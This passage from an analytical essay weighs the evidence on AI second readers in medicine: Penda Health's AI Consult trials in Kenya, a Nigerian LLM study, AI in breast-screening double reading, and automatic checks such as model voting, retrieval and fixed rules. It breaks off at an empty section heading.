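Clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice, while the helpful advice made a difference in only 22% of the cases that needed it. Much of this gap probably reflects how adoption was counted rather than a preference for bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 37 most serious cases, they found that in most of them the AI had failed to flag a problem, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "adopt" such advice by leaving the record unchanged,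 as they did in 62% of all consultations, whereas helpful advice counted only if they changed something.

The explanation raises a different worry, that the AI will endorse the clinician's error and so fail as a second reader when the clinician most needs one.

### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda rebuilt AI Consult as a safety net. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each time the clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in less than three seconds on average. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem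 and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

Small details mattered a lot. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then clinicians had explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed red too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

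The alerts can catch omissions, which are hard for a clinician to notice alone. In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis left out the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his recorded heart rate was high. Through the stethoscope she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

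### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits, by the study's headline count. A panel of 108 physicians then rated 5,666 of the records without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

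Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57% to 49%. Error rates this high mean that the raters were strict, the care was poor, or both. The raters also agreed with one another only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error.

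The alerts did little at first. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinicians could see the warnings. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a management campaign that another hospital might not repeat.

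A green verdict from the AI was also weak evidence that a visit was free of errors, at least by the panel's standard. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the AI's last verdict on the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the colours did not predict errors.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the AI's advice had not created a new danger in any of the reported cases. Two reports concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without AI. The software had produced several red alerts, but it was running in shadow mode, so nobody saw them. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had AI Consult but may not have seen its red alerts, which were still unreliable in the first month. Three other reports described problems the AI had missed,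 including a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and employs several of its authors. The raters saw only the written record, which is a more serious limitation. AI Consult comments on that record, and clinicians who had it wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in their notes rather than their care. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the non-AI group weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

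### The 2026 trial: no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested whether the safety net helps patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at the 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

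Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians gave an odds ratio of 0.77, which would mean 23% lower odds of failure with AI. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The records again looked better with AI. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the specific decisions measured hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with AI and 79% without, and clinicians were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition with AI.

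The same panel examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Since only 82 alerts were neutral or worse, at least 634 of those decisions concerned safe and appropriate alerts, which clinicians had presumably ignored or followed only in part. Clinicians in this trial under-used good alerts much more often than they followed bad ones.

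The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, far too few to compare. The trial found no sign of harm but was too small to rule out rare harm.

### How the raw rates and the adjusted ratio can disagree

It seems odd that failures were slightly more common with AI while the adjusted ratio favours it. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. Suppose that one busy clinic sees sicker patients than another, and that the AI cuts failures by a quarter in both:

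| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Total | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The AI looks slightly harmful in the total because three-quarters of its patients came from the clinic where more treatments fail anyway. Comparing patients within each clinic shows the benefit.

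The Kenyan groups were split very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 24 patients without AI and 329 with it, and another contributed 585 without and 90 with. The researchers had assigned clinicians rather than patients, and the clinicians' shifts were not balanced across the clinics. This imbalance is a likely reason for the reversal, but it is unproven because Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or give failure rates for each clinic. Differences between individual clinicians could have contributed too.

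The adjusted ratio deserves more weight than the raw rates because it was the main analysis and accounts for the imbalance. But it is a model estimate, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. Michigan Public reports it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could suggest that fewer treatments failed in the AI group, when eight more did. At most, the trial supports the conclusion that AI Consult probably prevents between 0 and 13 failures per 1,000 patients, with a small chance that it adds one.

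### Why better decisions may not show up within 14 days

Most people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that gets better by itself. A child with a cold recovers whether or not the clinician prescribes a useless antibiotic, so correcting the prescription improves the decision without changing the outcome. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

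A rough calculation shows how much of an improvement can disappear this way. In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about 7% of visits, or 700 in 10,000. Suppose one treatment error in 50 leads to a failure within 14 days. Preventing 700 errors then prevents 14 failures, which reduces the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.86%. A trial would need roughly 300,000 patients to detect that change reliably. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have required the AI to prevent half of all failures. Bilal Mateen, another investigator, told Michigan Public that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people.

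Two weeks is also too short for some of the benefits to appear. Untreated high blood pressure damages the heart over years, and the patient with tonsillitis would probably have felt better within 14 days with or without treatment for anaemia.

Patients' behaviour can be a misleading sign of the quality of their care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. A safety net that stops needless antibiotics could therefore send more people to another clinic, which an evaluator might count as a failure.

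### Or perhaps the decisions were not better

Another possible explanation for the missing benefit is that the AI improved the records more than the care. A study in two Nigerian clinics gives good reason to take this seriously. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined patients, wrote a plan, read an LLM's comments on it and then revised it if they wished. A physician on site then examined and treated the same patients, so no patient's care depended on the AI, and the physician could judge both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

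The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said they found the comments helpful. Outside physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After reading the comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They didn't detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

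The LLM made nearly four recommendations per patient. Following a recommendation on tests or prescriptions was about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the on-site physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

One reason is that the LLM had only the health worker's notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded for the same patient, its comments improved, but they closed only a small part of the gap between the two plans. If a health worker doesn't ask about a symptom, an AI that relies on the notes will miss it too, and so will a reviewer who judges the notes afterwards. The clinician, the AI and the reference standard then share the same error, which would make the system look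 better than it is.

The Nigerian study doesn't prove that the Kenyan improvement was only in the records. Its health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers and saw patients beyond their usual scope, and the LLM commented on their complete plan rather than sending alerts as they typed. The physicians on site could also have been wrong. But both Kenyan studies judged the quality of decisions from the records, so neither can rule out that only the records improved. *From model failure to system harm* draws on the Kenyan figures to recommend that hospitals separately monitor what the model recommends, what clinicians do with it and what happens to patients, since good results at one stage don't guarantee good results at the next.

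### When clinicians stop looking

All four orders fail if clinicians stop using the AI. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The department introduced it safely, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks. The pilot was short, and a busy emergency department is a hard place to introduce a new tool. Still, a trial that ended after the first week would have overestimated its use.

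Use of AI tools does not always decline. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 18 of 28 senior physicians used an LLM tool every day for a month, while five stopped after first trying it. That tool searched patients' records and answered questions, so it gave physicians something they had asked for, whereas a tool that looks for errors mostly interrupts them and adds work.

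Clinicians don't have to remember to open a safety net that runs automatically, like the second version of AI Consult, but they still have to act on what it finds. Even during Penda's campaign, when most clinicians were leaving fewer red warnings unresolved, those with the worst record improved at first and then began to get worse again before the study ended.

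## Two readers and an arbiter: the evidence from breast screening

The Kenyan trial could not establish whether the safety net helped patients, partly because so few came to harm within two weeks. Breast screening is easier to study. Radiologists read every woman's images, so the check doesn't depend on someone asking for it. Screening finds only about 5 to 8 cancers per 1,000 women, but the programmes are so large that a trial can still include hundreds. The cancers that readers miss are usually found later, at the next screening or when a woman develops symptoms before then (an interval cancer). Researchers can then check which readers, human or AI, called the earlier images normal.

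### From two opinions to one decision

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how double reading works in Germany. Two radiologists independently examine four X-rays, two of each breast. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If at least one does, both readers and a head radiologist look at the images together and decide whether to recall her for more tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

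That last step is a form of arbitration, which settles disagreements between readers. Some British services arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others also review the women both readers want to recall. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so even in screening the two opinions are not always independent.

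A programme could do without an arbiter by recalling every woman who worries either reader, or only those who worry both. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. Each reader spots 70 of the cancers and wrongly flags 400 healthy women. The two readers agree on 60 of the cancers and on 100 of the healthy women they flag:

| Rule | Cancers found (of 100) | Healthy women recalled (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
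| One reader alone | 70 | 400 |
| Recall only if both are worried | 60 | 100 |
| Recall if either is worried | 80 | 700 |
| An arbiter settles disagreements | 75 | 200 |

Recalling a woman when either reader is worried finds 20 more cancers than requiring both to agree, but it also recalls 600 more healthy women. The arbiter in the last row reviews these 620 disputed cases, recognises 15 of the 20 cancers and wrongly recalls 100 of the 600 healthy women. Arbitration therefore finds more cancers than a single reader does and recalls fewer healthy women. Both readers overlook another 20 cancers, which are missed under every rule because the arbiter sees only disputed cases. If the readers' errors were independent, both would overlook only nine.

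Real programmes show a similar gain. In a Danish cohort described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers, while two readers with arbitration found 73.9%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who get a normal result, was about the same (97.8% and 97.9%).

### What older software taught about false marks

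The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammography in 1998, and such software soon became routine in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The radiologist first read the images, then switched on the software's marks and looked again at the marked spots.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that American clinics that adopted computer-aided detection software did about 20% more biopsies without clearly finding more cancers. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups.

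False marks are a likely reason. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, cite an earlier British study in which the older software made 1.59 false marks per woman. If 8 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, that is about 200 false marks for each such cancer. A radiologist who rejects that many marks will probably reject some correct ones too. The newer Google system that Warren and colleagues tested made 0.12 false marks per woman, or about 15 per cancer.

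### Four places to put the AI

Programmes have tried using AI to replace one of the two readers, to decide how many radiologists read each image, to mark suspicious areas, and to show a warning after a radiologist has called an image normal. Some programmes combine several of these uses.

Suppose a radiologist overlooks a small cancer that the AI rates as suspicious. The AI's role determines what happens next. If it replaces the second reader, the case goes to arbitration. If it sorts cases, it sends this one to a second radiologist. If it marks images, it circles the spot, and if it issues warnings, it prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

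The AI can also wrongly rate a cancer as harmless. If it has replaced a reader, the remaining radiologist has to spot the cancer and then persuade the arbiter. An AI that sorts images leaves this one with a single radiologist, who may look less carefully after seeing a low score. An AI that only gives warnings does the least damage, because it gives no warning and two radiologists still read the image.

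### MASAI: a sorter and a marker

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest test of any of these designs. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

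The radiologists could see the score while they read. Hernström and colleagues wanted it to make them less inclined to recall low-risk women and more watchful with high-risk ones. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to switch the marks on only after finishing their own reading. They were also supposed to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

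Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. False alarms were about the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, and the number of consensus meetings stayed about the same.

The main outcome took two more years to collect. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is a 12% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the procedure narrowly met that criterion. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by presenting the 12% reduction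 as established.

Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in detection is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031), but the percentages count a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed between screenings (an interval cancer). The interval cancer rates above correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group, although the two groups should have had nearly the same number.

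Chance may explain part of this excess. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them early is a real benefit. Others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). If all 65 were harmless, the AI group's 80.5% would fall to about 77%. The AI group had more of the slowest-growing invasive cancers (100 against 67), but it also had more of the aggressive ones, and no increase in the lowest-risk kind of early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The next screening round should help separate these explanations.

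The trial tested the scores, the marks and the reduced number of readers together, so we can't tell from it which of them produced the benefit. But it shows that a programme can drop the second radiologist for 93% of women without finding fewer cancers, if the remaining radiologist has this kind of help.

### PRAIM: a warning after the decision

The German PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Its software, made by Vara, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. As a safety net, the software also displayed a warning if a radiologist called an image normal that it had rated highly suspicious. The warning showed where the suspicious area was, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning.

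| Step | Examinations, of 260,739 in the AI group |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Warning shown | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists saw a warning in fewer than 1% of examinations. About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher rate than with the older software. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed these 204 cancers without the warnings. That claim may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of them independently. Radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer.

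The AI also missed cancers. Radiologists found 20 in examinations it had tagged as normal, and they recalled 1,905 women from that group to find them.

In PRAIM, the detection rate after statistical adjustment was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The comparison depends heavily on the adjustment because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. More than half of the increase in detection came from early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. Vara employs some of the researchers. Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, a problem that a randomised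 trial like MASAI avoids, PRAIM is better evidence of how radiologists respond to warnings than of how many extra cancers AI finds.

### When the arbiter overrules the AI

Replacing a reader with AI saves the most human reading but makes arbitration more important. Kelly and colleagues compared the decisions of Google's AI with those British readers had made for 115,973 women. The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. Before any arbitration, replacing one of the two human readers with the AI added 231 cancer detections and lost 40.

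Warren and colleagues then tested how much of that gain survives arbitration. They took the records of 45,602 women from two London services and had 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the disputed cases. In one version the opinions came from two humans, and in the other from one human and the AI. The women had all been screened years earlier, so the decisions affected nobody's care. The counts below, worked out from the reported percentages, cover the 371 cancers that had surfaced only after the original screening:

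| Later cancers | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

The AI was a useful second reader in the sense that it flagged many cancers the humans had missed. The arbiters then dismissed most of these cases. Across all cancers, the pair with the AI ended up finding 49.2% and the human pair 48.0%, a difference that chance could explain. (The percentages are low because they include cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later.)

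The arbiters had some good reasons to doubt the AI. They overruled it in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. The AI had marked it correctly in about half of them, but in 36 it had marked only the wrong place. These women's images also carried an average of 1.27 false marks, ten times the usual rate. The arbiters correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 women without cancer. More than nine in ten of the cases they saw were false alarms, so a habit of dismissing the AI's findings would usually have led them to the right decision.

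Additional arbitration also offsets some of the time saved. With the AI as second reader, human readings fell by about half, but arbitrations rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of women at one service and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, respectively.

Readers don't necessarily trust an AI more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they corrected a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had read the images first (19.1% against 13.6%). Most of the corrections removed the AI's false alarms, but the radiologists also dismissed 13 of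 its correct findings. The study included only 220 women, nearly 40% of them with cancer, so the results could differ in ordinary screening.

A trial in live screening was somewhat more favourable to replacing one of two radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The increase in MASAI was 29%, perhaps because its radiologists had the AI's score and marks during their own reading. The two trials also used different software and comparisons, and the review advises against combining their results.

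Programmes that have capacity for extra work can keep both radiologists and add the AI. The British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, did this in live screening and found more cancers, with 6% more work and 11.3% more recalls. By the study's calculations, using the AI to sort cases instead could reduce the work by up to 44%, with one cancer missed.

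Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's AI at 12 live screening sites without showing anyone its answers. They had chosen its recall threshold using images from 2016. On images from 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. Had the system been in real use, it would have sent the arbiters a very large number of false alarms.

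### Cancers that are hard for both

Some cancers are hard for both radiologists and AI to detect, as expected from the formula for shared errors. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) studied 729 Australian women with cancer whose previous mammogram two radiologists had called normal. A panel reviewed those earlier mammograms and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to a recall. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the rest.

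The models also did worse on cancers that radiologists found hard to locate. The better model detected 95.5% of cancers when two experts drew almost identical boxes around them, but 90.8% when the boxes matched poorly.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding such a model to double reading could catch over 82% of the cancers that both radiologists miss. That is probably much too optimistic. The models also detected nearly 90% of the cancers that nobody could see on the earlier mammograms, so they were almost certainly tested on the later ones, where the cancers were easier to see. The study is better evidence that the same cancers tend to be difficult for radiologists and AI than it is of how many missed cancers an AI would have caught.

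Norwegian data are less favorable, because the AI did much better on cancers that radiologists had already found. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, it gave its highest score to 92.7% of the cancers found at screening but only 40.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers are too small to see at screening, or not there yet, so no reader could find them all.

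Improving an AI doesn't always make it a better second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of one system. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% for screen-detected cancers, which radiologists had caught without the AI, but stayed at about 45% for interval cancers.

The overlap is far from complete, as the 231 cancers gained in Kelly and colleagues' comparison show. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that humans sometimes overlook large cancers that an AI would catch.

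### What is missing when an LLM gives the advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates tasks such as reading images from open-ended reasoning about a patient. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Several features that make double reading work in screening are missing when a doctor asks an LLM what to do about a fever and a rash.

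A screening reader answers one question, whether to recall the woman, so disagreements are obvious, but two treatment plans nearly always differ somewhere. Wu and colleagues used written cases with about 42 possible actions each. If two readers agreed on each action 99% of the time, and their disagreements were spread at random, they would still differ on at least one action in about a third of cases. An arbiter would be far busier than in the British screening services, and many of the disputes would be trivial.

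The AI in screening also produces a score, so a programme can raise or lower the threshold to control how many cases go to arbitration. Free text has no score on which to set a threshold. A hospital could ask the LLM to rate its confidence, but that rating is a poor guide to its errors.

Recall is also a fairly safe response to doubt. It frightens healthy women and takes up clinic time, but it leads to more tests rather than straight to treatment. But when a clinician and an LLM disagree about whether to start a steroid, either choice could harm the patient. Acting whenever either is worried would mean giving every drug that either recommends.

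The biggest difference between breast screening and LLM advice is that errors in the advice often have no visible result. In screening, further scans, and a biopsy for some women, settle most recalls within weeks, and interval cancers reveal many of the misses within two years. Warren and colleagues could use these outcomes to tell when the arbiters had wrongly dismissed the AI's findings, but a hospital often couldn't judge an arbiter of LLM advice this way.

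Finally, both screening readers see the complete images, whereas an LLM usually has only the clinician's notes.

### What an arbiter would need

Amoei and colleagues propose sending disagreements between a clinician and an LLM to a second, uninvolved clinician. If the hospital deferred to one side instead, it would lose the benefit of two independent opinions. They haven't tested this proposal, but the screening studies suggest several conditions for making it work.

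Both answers have to be on record before anyone compares them. Someone then has to break the free text into separate decisions and pick out the differences that could seriously harm the patient. The hospital could use a different rule for each kind of decision. One reader's recommendation could be enough for a cheap, safe test, while a dangerous drug could require both readers to agree. With the infected heart valve, the resident would take blood cultures at once because one reader had recommended them, but would hold the steroid until the arbiter had decided.

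The arbiter would need access to the patient as well as the two answers, because both answers may omit a murmur that nobody recorded. The arbiter would also have to be quick. In Kelly and colleagues' live test, the typical delay before a mammogram's first human reading was two days, which is acceptable in screening but could be fatal for a patient with an infected heart valve.

Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how the cases flagged by the AI turned out, so that the readers learn when to believe it. In screening, follow-up tests and later cancers make this possible. An arbiter of LLM advice would often wait months to learn how a case turned out, and for many patients would never find out.

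## When one AI system reviews another

Few hospitals have a spare specialist to arbitrate every disagreement between a clinician and an LLM. Another AI system could review each piece of advice within minutes, at any hour, and its reviews wouldn't become less thorough after a long run of sound answers. But it may be wrong about the same cases as the system it checks, and it may raise so many false alarms that clinicians stop reading them.

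### Four automatic checks

The simplest check is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. A second model can also read the first one's advice and correct it. A program can compare the advice with retrieved guidelines and articles, or with fixed rules such as dose limits, recorded allergies and lists of dangerous drug interactions.

| Check | Can catch | Usually misses |
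|---|---|---|
| Same model, majority of several runs | Errors that come and go | Errors the model makes every time |
| Second model as reviewer | Errors the second model doesn't share | Shared errors |
| Retrieved sources | Invented references, outdated doses | True statements that don't apply to this patient |
| Fixed rules | Overdoses, recorded allergies, known interactions | Wrong diagnoses, most omissions |

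Suppose a hospital ran all four checks on the advice for the patient with the infected heart valve, which recommended a steroid and left out blood cultures. Asking the model again would probably produce the same answer, because the notes that misled it haven't changed. A retrieved guideline would confirm that steroids treat the inflammatory disease. The rules would allow the steroid because the dose is normal and the patient isn't allergic to it. The second model has the best chance of catching the error, because several weeks of fever might lead it to suggest blood cultures. None of the four checks can take account of a murmur that nobody recorded.

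### Three runs and a vote

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about a patient and has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently on each run. The majority of three runs is wrong if two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Five runs would bring this down to 0.9%. But if the model is wrong on this patient every time, adding runs won't help, because they will all agree on the wrong answer. If it is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three runs will be wrong 65% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single run.

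The benefit therefore depends on how many errors are of each kind. Suppose that, of the 200 harmful answers in 10,000 consultations, 150 come from cases the model always gets wrong and 50 from cases it gets wrong a tenth of the time:

| Cases | Chance of a harmful answer | Harmful answers, one run | Harmful answers, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 150 | 150 |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 14 |
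| 9,350 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 164 |

Voting removes 36 of the 200 errors, and no number of extra runs could raise that above 50. With real models, voting may remove a smaller share. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, voting over repeated runs barely reduced high-risk errors, so the models probably made most of those errors on nearly every run.

Voting can also make omissions more common. If a model mentions blood cultures in 40% of its runs, a majority vote across three runs will include them only 35% of the time. Keeping every suggestion that appears in any of the three runs would include them 78% of the time, but it would also keep every bad idea that appeared once. As in arbitration, the looser rule suits cheap, safe tests better than drugs.

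Different models can vote too. Wind and colleagues tried four groups of three models on the same 200 radiology questions. The groups did better than the average model, but on average they were less accurate and made more high-risk errors than their best member. The vote of one group, made up of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, was wrong on 29 questions. On 14 of those, all three models chose the same wrong option, so a clinician would have seen no disagreement to signal the error.

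When the three models also received text retrieved from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, the vote was wrong on 26 questions, but all three chose the same wrong option in 18 of them, four more than without the text. The shared text may have led them to the same mistakes, though a difference of four questions could also be chance.

### Looking it up

Good sources can help far more than voting. Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a short explanation that clinicians had written for each question. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. However, the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so these figures are the most a perfect search could achieve.

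Ordinary searches worked much less well than the clinicians' explanation. With text from a single search of Radiopaedia, accuracy was 76.0% and high-risk errors were 9.6%. A more elaborate, multi-step search raised accuracy to 78.1%, but high-risk errors were slightly higher, at 10.3%. Adding one distracting sentence to the clinicians' explanation raised high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%.

In these tests the models read the sources before answering. A separate checker that looks up each claim afterwards would still have to find the right page and decide whether it applies to the patient. It would also have trouble detecting omissions, because advice that never mentions blood cultures contains no claim about them to look up. To find missing steps, the checker would have to compare the advice with a guideline, which works only if the guideline is for the right disease.

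The results in the current version of NOHARM, by Wu and colleagues, are more encouraging. The four clinical tools that search the medical literature had the lowest rates of severe error, and their scores fell less than those of general LLMs when irrelevant details of a case changed. The tools' makers have probably tuned them for medicine in other ways, so retrieval may not explain all of the difference.

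### Fixed rules

Fixed rules are much older than LLMs and fail for different reasons. A program that compares a dose with a table gives the same result every time, and it will catch a tenfold overdose however confident the surrounding prose sounds. If an LLM's errors are scattered across cases, it also helps that the program can check every prescription at almost no cost.

The rules need the drug, the dose and the patient's weight in separate fields, so something has to extract them from the free text first. If an LLM does this, it may misread an abbreviation, as the first version of AI Consult did, and the rule will then check the wrong information. The rules also depend on the patient's record, so they miss allergies that nobody entered and give false warnings when nausea was recorded as an allergy.

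David Classen and colleagues (2020) examined how well such rules work in American hospitals, using tests in which staff entered dangerous orders for invented patients to see whether the software would respond. By 2018, the average hospital scored about 86% on basic checks, such as allergies, but only 46% on advanced ones, such as whether a drug is safe given the patient's laboratory results. The advanced checks combine more facts about the patient, and much of an LLM's advice would need checks like these or harder ones.

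Rules can catch omissions that somebody has anticipated. For example, a rule can require a kidney test whenever a doctor starts a patient on a certain drug. But nobody can write a rule for every step that an open-ended plan might leave out.

### An adviser and its reviewers

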